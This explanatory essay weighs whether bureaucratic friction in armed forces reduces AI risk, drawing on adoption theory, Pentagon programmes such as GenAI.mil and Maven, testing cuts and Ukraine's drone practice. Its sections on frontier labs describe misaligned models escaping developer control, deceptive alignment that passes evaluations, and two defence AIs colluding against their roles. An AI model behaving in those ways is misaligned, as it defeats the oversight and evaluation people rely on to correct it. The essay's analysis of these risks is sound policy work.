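# Does slow military adoption of AI reduce risk if the main danger lies in frontier labs?

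## What is the argument that slow armed forces make AI safer?

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. These companies are called frontier labs. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise documents and interpret images, so a bank, a hospital and an army can all use the same one. Armed forces now buy from frontier labs, but they often take years to put a new technology to use. Procurement rules, testing, training, doctrine (a force's official guidance on how it fights), service culture and requirements for human approval all slow them down. Together, these are called organisational friction.

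Some analysts see the obstacles that slow military adoption of AI as a protection. An AI system can mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank or lead a commander to act too fast in a crisis, but it can do neither in a force that has not adopted it. Others think the worst dangers arise earlier, inside the labs. Their main worry is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues objectives other than those its developers or users intended. A misaligned model might do great damage from a lab's own computers before any soldier had used it, and slow military adoption would not prevent that.

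### Why some technologies spread slowly through armed forces

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains military delay with his adoption-capacity theory, which holds that the money and organisational change an innovation demands influence how fast it spreads and who gains from it. The money needed depends on the price of each unit of hardware and on whether the technology is commercial or purely military. Commercial technology usually spreads faster because companies sell it abroad and competitors copy it, as happened with railways in the nineteenth century but not with stealth aircraft. The organisational change needed depends on how much the innovation disrupts the task a force regards as its core purpose and the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

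The aircraft carrier is Horowitz's main example. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but its admirals had made their careers in battleships and at first wanted carriers only to launch spotter planes for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to the battleship and turned the carrier into a floating airfield with its own striking power. Carrying out the idea was hard even after everyone understood it, and the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed.

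Training an advanced AI model takes a great deal of computing power, but running a finished one takes far less, and software is easy to copy. How much an armed force must reorganise to adopt AI depends on the use. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video with image-recognition software, met little resistance because it threatened no prestigious job and left the services organised as before. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, might have changed who mattered in naval aviation. The US military did not fund its production, which Horowitz attributes to bureaucratic resistance.

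These examples suggest that friction depends on how much a technology disrupts the organisation rather than how dangerous it is. Armed forces could quickly adopt software that speeds up the choice of targets if it left ranks and careers unchanged, while a harmless reform of supply depots could stall for years. The argument for friction therefore cannot assume that they delay the riskiest uses longest.

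Horowitz also worries about slow adoption. In the ChinaTalk interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he rejects the assumption that a technical breakthrough amounts to government adoption. He fears that American companies will lead in breakthroughs while the US government lags in using them, and suggests that China might get the technology later but adopt it faster.

### Invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion

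In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It divides the path from AI research to its effects into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products and applications that use those methods. Adoption is a person, team or firm deciding to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which its use grows. Each stage moves at its own pace. Electric dynamos took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to rebuild their plants around production lines and change how they hired, trained and organised workers.

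In an army, the language model would count as an invention, and a program that uses it to draft intelligence summaries would be an innovation. Adoption would happen when a headquarters decided to use the program and retrained its staff, and diffusion would follow as other headquarters did the same. (Horowitz uses "military innovation" for a large change in how a force fights, which in this scheme belongs under adoption and diffusion.) Organisational friction slows the later stages, but an army's procurement office has no control over how fast a lab invents. A lab could finish several generations of model while the office was still approving one.

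### The argument, step by step

With these terms the case for friction takes a simple form:

1. AI does harm when people use it, not when developers build it.
2. Armed forces are slow to use it.
3. Delay gives developers, testers and commanders time to find faults and fix them.
4. Slow military adoption therefore reduces the harm that AI does.

Delay could expose faults through a series of gates that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in ordinary organisations. A system has to perform reliably in less critical work before anyone gives it power over consequential decisions, and a system that takes instructions too literally fails at that stage. Yet one of their own cases shows that time spent testing is not enough. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of the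 cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which happens only after someone suspects the disease. More months of the same internal testing would probably not have revealed the mistake. The third step of the argument therefore requires testing under conditions close to real use.

Morgan Plummer, a former US Army officer and defence official now at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the military case most directly. In *The Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025) writes that the Pentagon's slow approach, even if it comes mostly from bureaucratic inertia, "may be the only thing saving the Pentagon from its own enthusiasm". As evidence, Plummer lists technologies that the US military reorganised around too soon. In the 1950s the Army expected tactical nuclear weapons to decide the next war, so it replaced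 its regiments with "Pentomic" formations of five battle groups that could disperse and survive on an atomic battlefield. The weapons proved politically unusable, and the battle groups were too small for prolonged combat. In the early 2000s the Army began to redesign itself around Future Combat Systems, a plan for automated and unmanned formations. The technology never matured, and the Army cancelled the plan after spending tens of billions of dollars.

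Plummer expects the same mistake with AI because current systems break easily. In one test, marines hidden in a cardboard box walked up to an autonomous weapon system without its sensors detecting them. Language models produce false statements that sound confident, and in battle the data is poor and enemies try to deceive.

Plummer wants the Pentagon to use AI now in intelligence analysis, logistics, training and administration, and to hold off only on building new formations and doctrine around it. During the delay, Plummer wants safety certification of every AI system the department buys, field experiments with operators, and an independent red team (testers who try to break a system as an enemy would) to examine any AI before it enters a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

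The historical cases support this advice better than they support friction in general. The harm in the Pentomic episode was lost readiness, which is serious for an army but far less severe than the catastrophes that AI safety researchers fear. Friction can stop a force from adopting a bad idea, but it can also prolong one already adopted. It did not prevent the Pentomic reorganisation, and by Plummer's account, the Pentagon's slow planning and budgeting process stretched the transformation over nearly a decade, during which the Army was less fit for its real missions.

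Narayanan and Kapoor supply the broader claim behind the first step. Their *AI as Normal Technology* holds that AI's benefits and harms come "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their 2025 restatement, drops the word "primarily" and says that risks become real at deployment. They reason that a long causal chain runs from a more capable model to an effect on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They apply the same distinction to rivalry between states. They write that American rhetoric about a race with China has been "strongly focused on model development (invention)", and that they had seen no matching rush to adopt AI carelessly. On that view, a race to build models need not be very dangerous as long as adoption stays careful.

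Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply this reasoning to armed forces. "We explicitly exclude military AI from our analysis," they write, because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. One of their reasons for being less worried about civilian AI also applies poorly to armed forces. They expect no race between countries to adopt civilian AI unsafely, since a country that regulates badly mostly suffers its own accidents. They compare this with nuclear power, which never had an arms race. Nuclear weapons did have one, and they accept that military AI is a cause for concern.

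Slow diffusion supports their forecast of gradual economic change, but their safety case rests chiefly on the claim that people can control AI systems, through monitoring, restricted access and similar means, without first solving misalignment. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that an attacker can do harm without any slow process of organisational adoption. For example, a criminal group with a capable model can use it without writing doctrine or going through a procurement office.

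### The labs as users

The most direct objection to the first step comes from the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human ability. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), they argue that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned against reading too much into such counts. Although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The forecasters reply that a short session can matter a great deal if it shapes a government's policy.

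A more damaging objection is that the labs are themselves important adopters. The AI Futures Project names them alongside government and the military. Labs face little regulation, their staff are expert users of AI, and few obstacles keep them from using a new model the day it is ready. They also use models in their own work that the public has never seen. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical essay, cites Anthropic's statement in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. A defender of friction can still insist that harm comes from use. But the first user is then the lab, which has almost none of the constraints that slow an army, so the army's slowness is a poor guide to the danger.

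The forecasters also object to the exclusion of military AI, because they regard the military as central to arms races. The best American AI comes from companies such as OpenAI and Google rather than arms makers such as Lockheed Martin, so they argue that military considerations will stop the US government from restraining the civilian industry when it should. If they are right, an armed force can add to the danger just by wanting powerful AI, years before its units use any in real operations.

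The two camps disagree about how far AI can advance inside a lab. The forecasters expect recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, to produce extreme capabilities quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design cannot remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems. For example, some knowledge comes only from experiments on people and organisations, and societies limit how fast anyone may run them. If these bottlenecks hold, even a very capable model must pass through outside institutions before it can do great harm, so friction in those institutions offers some protection. That friction would come too late if a model could gain dangerous abilities and act on them from within the lab.

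Neither camp treats development as harmless. In a joint essay of November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agreed that rapid capability gains in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls the "normal technology" framework correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one that recursive self-improvement might bring. In a separate note, Narayanan describes human bottlenecks as essential to staying in control and says that control could break under "full RSI", a closed loop of self-improvement. Narayanan does not think such a loop is close, but others do. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, warned in November 2026 of a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Even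 the best-known defenders of the view that harm comes from deployment therefore don't claim that all of it does, though they still think most of the risk lies there.

### Three kinds of danger

The dispute is easier to settle piece by piece, because military delay affects different dangers differently.

Risks from military use are those that can cause harm only once armed forces use a system. For example, a targeting program might fail against simple camouflage, or a planning tool might hurry a commander into escalation. The argument for slow adoption is strongest for these risks, because delay at least postpones the harm. Whether delay also reduces the harm depends on what testers and operators learn in the meantime.

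Frontier AI development creates risks even if no armed force ever uses the models. A misaligned model could escape its developers' control during internal use, or a criminal could misuse a model that a lab has released or failed to guard. Slow military adoption could reduce these risks only indirectly, for example if weaker military demand led the labs to race less.

Some flaws that arise in a lab cause harm through military use. For example, a lab might train a model with a hidden objective, fail to notice, and sell it to a defence ministry, which connects it to weapons or command systems. The AI Futures Project imagines an extreme version, in which the United States and China each rely on a misaligned AI for defence against the other, and the two AIs ignore their assigned roles and make a deal with each other. Slow adoption would keep such a model away from weapons for a while without fixing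 the flaw.

Testing during the delay might find the flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly hopeful about this because developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect deception. The hard case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under evaluation and turns harmful once it has enough power. Such a model could pass every check in a careful procurement process. In the Asterisk essay, both camps expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss, and they advise against giving any system enough power to cause a catastrophe if misaligned. For an armed force, following that advice means limiting what it connects a model to, however long it has waited to adopt it.

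## How slow are armed forces in adopting AI?

The second step in the argument for friction, that armed forces are slow to use AI, is true of some uses and false of others. The US military can take years to make a change. The Army set out in 2013 to replace a fitness test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run, made a six-event version official in 2022, and replaced that version in June 2025. But after the Pentagon opened a portal to commercial AI models in December 2025, more than half of its three million personnel used it within ten months.

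### Eight sources of delay

Steckler (2026) tells the story of the fitness test in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A former Army aviation officer, Steckler interviewed defence officials, Ukrainian soldiers and people in the drone industry, and sorted what slows the US military into eight barriers. The study concentrates on autonomous drones, which navigate and make decisions without a human pilot, but most of the barriers affect other uses of AI too:

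1. Technical problems: a small drone cannot carry the sensors, batteries and computing power that reliable autonomy needs.
2. Cultural inertia: officers who built their careers on existing aircraft and tactics fit new machines into old ways of fighting.
3. Bureaucratic processes: rules on requirements and contracts, and offices with overlapping duties, hold up each purchase.
4. Political obstacles: Congress controls the money in detail and often protects older systems that employ voters.
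5. Industrial challenges: American factories cannot yet make cheap drones in large numbers, least of all without Chinese parts.
6. Testing and evaluation: the military has to show that a system works under realistic combat conditions before it buys at scale.
7. Integration complexities: units need trained operators, doctrine, spare parts, radio frequencies and safe airspace before a new system is any use to them.
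8. Oversight constraints: commanders must approve missions and the use of force, which limits how fast even a finished system can act.

A defence secretary can remove some of these barriers by order. The Pentagon has already abolished its notoriously slow formal process for setting requirements for new weapons. But an order can't make batteries lighter or give a platoon the skill to fly drones. The barriers also come roughly one after another, so a force that buys drones faster may still be unable to use them until it has trained operators.

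### The Apache and the Shadow

The Army's attempt to team helicopters with drones shows how culture and poor integration can waste a decade even when the machines are available. In Iraq in 2006, an aviation brigade paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. Its commander said missions succeeded 80% of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95% when they worked together. The drone unit, Task Force ODIN, kept changing its hardware and software and assigned each job to whichever aircraft was suited to the work.

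From 2014 the Army tried a similar pairing with a narrower aim. It was retiring a scout helicopter and chose to fill the gap with the RQ-7 Shadow, a familiar drone that an Apache pilot could take control of. The Shadow would find and mark targets while the Apache stayed behind cover. Steckler argues that the Army treated the drone as an accessory for helicopter pilots and never asked whether a mix of aircraft might allow a different way of fighting.

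The pairing worked badly. The Shadow needed a lengthy launch sequence, while Apache crews could take off quickly and fly in wind and rain that the drone could not handle. The drone's controls fitted poorly into the cockpit, so busy pilots had to look away from their own sensors to deal with technical faults. Infantry brigades had valued the Shadow for surveillance, but a former operator told Steckler that aviation units saw it as "just a liability". Some units left it behind when they deployed to combat.

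The Army continued the programme until 2025 and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. Steckler blames a culture that promoted officers who reported success and gave junior leaders no good way to report failure. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the programme. Steckler's account is therefore well informed, but it is one participant's view.

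The Shadow was a remotely controlled aircraft, so the case is evidence about how the Army adopts unmanned machines rather than about AI. It still bears on the argument for friction, which depends on people using delays to find and fix faults. Units found the Shadow's faults early, but the Army did not act on them for years.

The Pentagon's Replicator Initiative ran into different barriers. In 2023 officials promised thousands of expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but by August 2025 they had delivered only hundreds. To avoid creating new bureaucracy, they had given Replicator no budget of its own. Its money came through the armed services, which insisted on their usual contracts and chose the aircraft by committee. Most of the drones delivered were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

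Armed forces can adopt hardware quickly when they don't have to change much to use it. In summer 2025 SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, an attack drone it had reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. US forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. SpektreWorks had a proven design to copy, and the drone was cheap enough to be expendable.

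### Chatbots and target lists

Software has spread much faster than autonomous drones. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, estimated that the department had only about 80,000 users of generative AI in January 2025. The GenAI.mil portal opened that December with Google's Gemini models. Mazol said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used the portal (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

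Mazol's figure may have been out of date, since Kelley (2026) had reported nearly the same number at the start of July in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026) reported a higher count in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about civilian user numbers applies here too, since many people try a chatbot without changing how they work. The half a million "power users", about one in six of the department's personnel, are better evidence of adoption. Mazol described them as people who seem to use generative AI almost every day to do their jobs. Much of that use is office work, such as drafting documents and filling in travel forms, so it is weak evidence of how the force fights.

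Maven, the drone-video programme that Horowitz described, comes closer to combat. It has grown into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up target selection. Steckler reports an official's figures for how many targets it helps the military process each day: under 100 before computer vision (software that recognises objects in images), 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once the system included Claude, Anthropic's frontier model, which streamlined the operators' work.

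These figures describe how many targets the system can handle, not how many the military attacks. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US commanders used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Katrina Manson, author of a book about Maven, says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the US had never used the system in combat on such a scale, but that the number of strikes need not be due to AI. Speed also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In a 2024 evaluation that Kane and Chaudhry cite, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

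The number of people using Maven has also grown quickly, from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The following month, the Marines opened it to all their commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). A Pentagon official says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). If so, units are reorganising their work around Maven, which is stronger evidence of adoption than the number of users.

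Maven's rapid growth followed years of slower development that began in 2017. By the time frontier models were good enough to help, the platform already had users, data and a place in the targeting process, so adding Claude meant changing one component of a working system. War then gave commanders a reason to sign up. Future delays may therefore be shorter than past ones, because the next model can go into the same platform.

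### A thirty-day target

The Pentagon's leaders now want to remove obstacles to adopting AI. On 9 January, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future model purchases.

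The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute, including rules on testing and contracting. Officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data must justify the refusal within seven days. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. Hegseth also set up seven "pace-setting projects", one of which develops AI agents (programs that complete tasks in several steps) for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Each project was to give a first demonstration within six months.

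Hegseth's reason was that the department must accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", which could mean agreement between offices or AI systems doing what people intend. On either reading, he was telling the department to accept more risk in return for speed. If the department met the 30-day target, the delay that the argument for friction relies on would shrink to a month for the models the target covers.

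The department is still far from that pace. When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, officials said that OpenAI's ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude would soon join Gemini. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It launched on 31 August, about eight weeks later than expected and almost nine months after the portal opened. The launch followed months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Grok arrived on the same day, but a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon kept Claude off the platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

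Even then, the department had cleared ChatGPT and Grok only for sensitive but unclassified information. The delay shows that security approval can still hold up a well-known product that the Pentagon's leaders were eager to have. It is not a direct test of the 30-day target, because admitting a new company's product takes more work than updating one already on the platform, so OpenAI's later models may arrive faster.

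Kane and Chaudhry find the same problem across the department. Before a system can run on a government network, officials must certify that it is secure, which can take 12 to 18 months. In a mid-2026 survey of the department's decision-makers, none reported completing certification in under six months. The pace-setting projects missed their July deadline for first demonstrations. The Barrier Removal Board can waive rules but can't fix the department's shortage of engineers and testers.

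Computing power is also scarce. At the September conference that Harper covered, Mazol said the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund its own secure centres, which would take years to build.

The department can nevertheless move fast when its leaders prioritise something. Kane and Chaudhry note that on 1 May it raised the number of frontier AI vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Authorising a vendor removes one of the longest waits, but doesn't by itself give analysts access to the vendor's model.

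### Do armed forces adopt faster than civilians?

Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their argument that AI spreads slowly. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) examines it and concludes that armed forces are adopting AI faster than most civilian institutions. Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, argues that companies and hospitals are cautious because their mistakes bring lawsuits, lost money and damaged reputations. In armed forces, Sullivan argues, that caution is weakened by competition, secrecy and the fact that the harm falls on other people.

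The argument from competition is that even a small advantage can matter in war and commanders cannot be sure what an enemy will field, so they prepare for the worst and adopt AI early. They often do this through urgent procedures that bypass normal purchasing. Hegseth's threat to review the funding of exercises without AI adds to the pressure. Sullivan sees no parallel in the private sector, where firms mostly choose for themselves when to adopt AI.

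Failure also does less harm to the institution. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, so it could withstand the failure of one of them, and taxpayers would pay for it. On the battlefield, civilians suffer much of the harm. Sullivan writes that AI tools helped Israel's forces increase the number of targets they identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. The law of war requires expected civilian harm to be weighed separately for each strike, so a longer list of lawful targets can raise total civilian deaths even if every strike follows the rules.

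Secrecy then makes errors hard to see, because outsiders cannot check how often a classified system picks the wrong building, whereas a judge will notice when a chatbot invents a legal citation. Later events support Sullivan on this point. In autumn 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and removed most of its leaders' names from the public website. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven.

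Sullivan and Steckler contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Sullivan explains why leaders want AI quickly and face few penalties for rushing, while Steckler explains why orders from the top often fail to change what units do. Their examples also differ, since Sullivan writes mostly about chatbots and targeting software, which Steckler agrees are simpler to build and spread than autonomous drones.

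Sullivan's mechanisms can also slow a force down. Secrecy hides mistakes, but it also means a new engineer may wait most of a year for a security clearance, and some work can't be done in ordinary data centres. Spending other people's money makes it easier to start a project, but also to keep a bad one. The Army could persist with the Shadow for a decade partly because taxpayers were paying, whereas a company losing its own money would have had more reason to stop.

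The comparison with civilian life is also less clear than Sullivan suggests. Health care is the main civilian example of caution, but the doctors in the AI Futures Project's example mostly used ChatGPT without going through their hospitals. Military staff are less able to do this, especially on classified networks, where they can use only what the department has approved. Official approval therefore matters more in an armed force, and GenAI.mil suggests that use can spread very quickly after approval.

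### Ukraine and China

Ukraine shows how much war can speed up adoption. Before 2022 its forces took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and Steckler reports that they have since done it in as little as two weeks. Through the Test in Ukraine programme, foreign companies try out weapons at the front and get combat results almost immediately. Culture was an obstacle there too. Senior Ukrainian leaders at first resisted the small, cheap drones that pilots fly through a video headset, and accepted them only when front-line units needed them to hold territory.

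Yet Ukraine has not adopted fully autonomous drones on a large scale. Its companies sell guidance modules for about $300 that keep a drone on course to a target after it loses contact with its pilot. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A person still flies the drone for most of the mission, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Ukraine has strong reason to replace those pilots because it is fighting for its survival, and its approvals take only weeks, so the remaining obstacle is largely technical. The best object-recognition models that can run on a drone perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions, and models capable of more complex reasoning are too slow for combat.

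The evidence on China's armed forces is much thinner. Sullivan lists China among the countries racing to integrate military AI, and Steckler says it has invested in the means of diffusion that the United States and its allies find hardest. China's clearest advantage is its industry. Chinese drones make up more than 80% of the world's commercial market, so manufacturing capacity would be a smaller barrier for China than for the United States. China also reportedly trains soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", including how to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. This shows that China expects to face AI in battle, but not how widely its own units use it.

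Neither author has figures for China like those for GenAI.mil or Maven. Horowitz fears that China might get the technology later but adopt it faster, which is plausible, but this evidence is not enough to show whether he is right. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its forces have not had the pressure that changed Ukrainian practice, and they may not be able to use drones well even though China can build many of them.

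### Where delay remains

AI tools for analysis, planning and targeting support now face the least delay. They run on existing computers and help people do jobs they already have, so a force can adopt them without new units or new kinds of officer. Most remaining delays come from waiting for security approval and computing power. Each can take months, but the Pentagon plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks as well.

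Autonomy is still coming slowly to physical systems, especially small, cheap drones. Larger aircraft have room for better sensors and computers, and Steckler expects them to get capable autonomy sooner.

Doctrine changes slowly even when the technology works. Replicator delivered its drones without new doctrine for them. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Yemen's Houthi forces, a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler judges that even Maven has made American air strikes faster and more numerous without changing how the United States fights.

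Human approval falls between these extremes, because commanders can tighten or relax it. Pilots told Steckler that permission to fire took about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The difference came from the rules, so leaders can speed up strikes by changing them, without waiting for better technology.

This pattern is close to Plummer's advice except in targeting, where Plummer wanted independent testing first. The Pentagon put a frontier model into its main targeting system although, according to Kane and Chaudhry, it had no office able to evaluate such models independently at the scale required.

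## Does slow adoption reduce battlefield accidents?

Slow adoption postpones battlefield accidents, but it makes a system safer only if someone uses the time to find and fix its faults. In the United States, much of that time is spent on other things, and in May 2025 the Pentagon made deep cuts to the office that oversees its combat testing.

### How an accident happens

A fielded system is one that units use in real operations. For it to cause an accident, it must have a fault, such as an error in its software or data. A unit must then use it in conditions that expose the fault, and the people supervising it must fail to catch the resulting error before it does harm.

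Suppose a force uses a targeting program 10,000 times a year, 1% of those uses expose a fault that causes an error, and operators miss one in ten of those errors. The force should expect about 10 accidents a year (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1).

Each kind of friction changes a different part of the calculation. Slow purchasing and security approval keep the number of uses at zero, which prevents 10 accidents for each year of waiting but none once the program arrives. Testing that halves the share of uses exposing a fault prevents five accidents a year for as long as the force keeps the program. Training and human approval help people catch errors. If commanders rush operators so much that the operators miss half the errors, the force should expect 50 accidents a year.

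*Off Target* (2026), a paper on AI in national security from the think tank CNAS, describes two opposite failures of the Patriot air defence system. In 1991 a software error in one battery's timing system kept it from intercepting a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

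People supervised the batteries in 2003 but could do little. Kane and Chaudhry write that the batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, which had taught operators to trust whatever the system reported. A Defense Science Board task force later found that operators had no way to question the sensors once the system's assumptions no longer held. Human approval prevents accidents only if the person approving has an independent way to tell that the machine is wrong.

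Delaying a system protects people from the harm it does, but not from the harm it was supposed to prevent. If there had been no Patriots in Iraq in 2003, the three aircrew would not have died in that way. But the soldiers in Dhahran in 1991 would still have had no defence against the Scud if the Patriot had not been there.

### What testing finds

Testing worked well but slowly for THAAD, an American missile defence system. Steckler reports that the military ordered it in 1992 and began testing it in 1995. Years of failed tests followed, which the manufacturer, Lockheed, blamed on rushed development and poor quality control. The first THAAD system reached a unit in 2008. The early failures happened on test ranges, before anyone relied on the system for protection.

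The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, fared worse. The Navy wanted it urgently, signed a $262 million contract in 2012 and saw it fly a year later. After six more years of development and of operational and safety assessments, the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019. In 2020 a series of accidents led the Navy to ground the fleet for months, and in 2024 it decided to retire the aircraft. The assessments may have prevented some accidents, but they clearly did not find every problem.

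Tests can also leave out the conditions that matter most. The Pentagon fielded Switchblade drones fairly quickly by its own standards, after limited initial testing. The drones were not ready for the heavy electronic jamming in Ukraine and performed poorly there. A longer test programme would have helped only if the testers had jammed the drones as an enemy would.

This problem is worse for modern AI. Engineers can check conventional software like the Patriot's by tracing its explicit rules, and CNAS judges that decades of investment in such checks have been reasonably effective. A neural network learns its behaviour from data and stores it in as many as trillions of numbers, so engineers can't work out what it will do by reading the code. They have to test it in many situations and hope these resemble the war in which soldiers will use it.

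Much of the delay in the US military involves no testing of this kind. Security certification, for example, checks whether a program would endanger the network it runs on. Kane and Chaudhry distinguish this from capability evaluation, which tests whether a system does what its vendor claims and how it fails. An image-recognition program could wait a year for its certificate without anyone checking whether it can tell a school from a barracks. Kane and Chaudhry therefore want the department to speed up certification and keep capability evaluation as a separate check that no one may relax.

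The Pentagon has been reducing its capacity to evaluate weapons. US law requires field testing of weapons under realistic combat conditions, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees that testing. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74% to the office's staff and 80% to its budget, according to Steckler. Kane and Chaudhry put the staff cut at roughly half, perhaps because the two sources count different groups of workers, and say that Hegseth allowed seven days to carry it out. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Two former directors warned that the cuts could leave the armed forces with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

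In the defence act for 2026, Congress authorised a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI across the department and a committee to oversee it. By August the deadlines for all three had passed and none of them existed.

### Racing to field

Armed forces can be slow overall and still rush the step that prevents accidents. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, but that believing in one is dangerous. A force that fears its rival will field AI first has a reason to shorten testing, and its rival then has the same reason. Scharre calls the result a "race to the bottom" on safety. (Frontier labs competing for customers face a similar temptation.)

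The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, shows that schedule pressure can cut testing short even without a rival. The programme planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state, in which a rotor loses lift. Under time pressure, it ran only 33. In April 2000, that condition caused a V-22 to crash, killing 19 service members. The programme's manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

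The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from conception to operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. The Pentagon's top acquisition official later called that decision "acquisition malpractice". Scharre concludes that sluggish bureaucracy is "no defense against shoddy testing and premature fielding". The risk of accidents depends on whether a force takes shortcuts in safety, and a late start doesn't prevent them. It may even encourage them, since a programme years behind schedule has more reason to skip a test.

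Armed forces also tolerate accidents more than most employers do. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, almost a third of all deaths in the services. Commanders accept some of these deaths as a consequence of preparing for war. With a new technology, though, they don't know how many deaths they are accepting, because no one knows the accident rate until the system has been tested. The Pentagon found out how dangerous the V-22 was through crashes that killed 30 people, without having weighed those deaths against the aircraft's value beforehand.

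Strict procedures can prevent accidents in the military. Scharre notes that American submarines have a very low accident rate because of the Navy's rigorous safety programme. But that programme covers a small, specialised community working with mature technology. Applying similar rigour under the Pentagon's 30-day target for new AI models would be much harder, because testers would have to repeat their work every few months on a system that can do many different tasks.

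### Two weeks in Ukraine

Ukraine has gone furthest in trading testing for speed. It can now approve an unmanned system in two weeks instead of a year or two. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that the troops were not worried about a drone failing at the front: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

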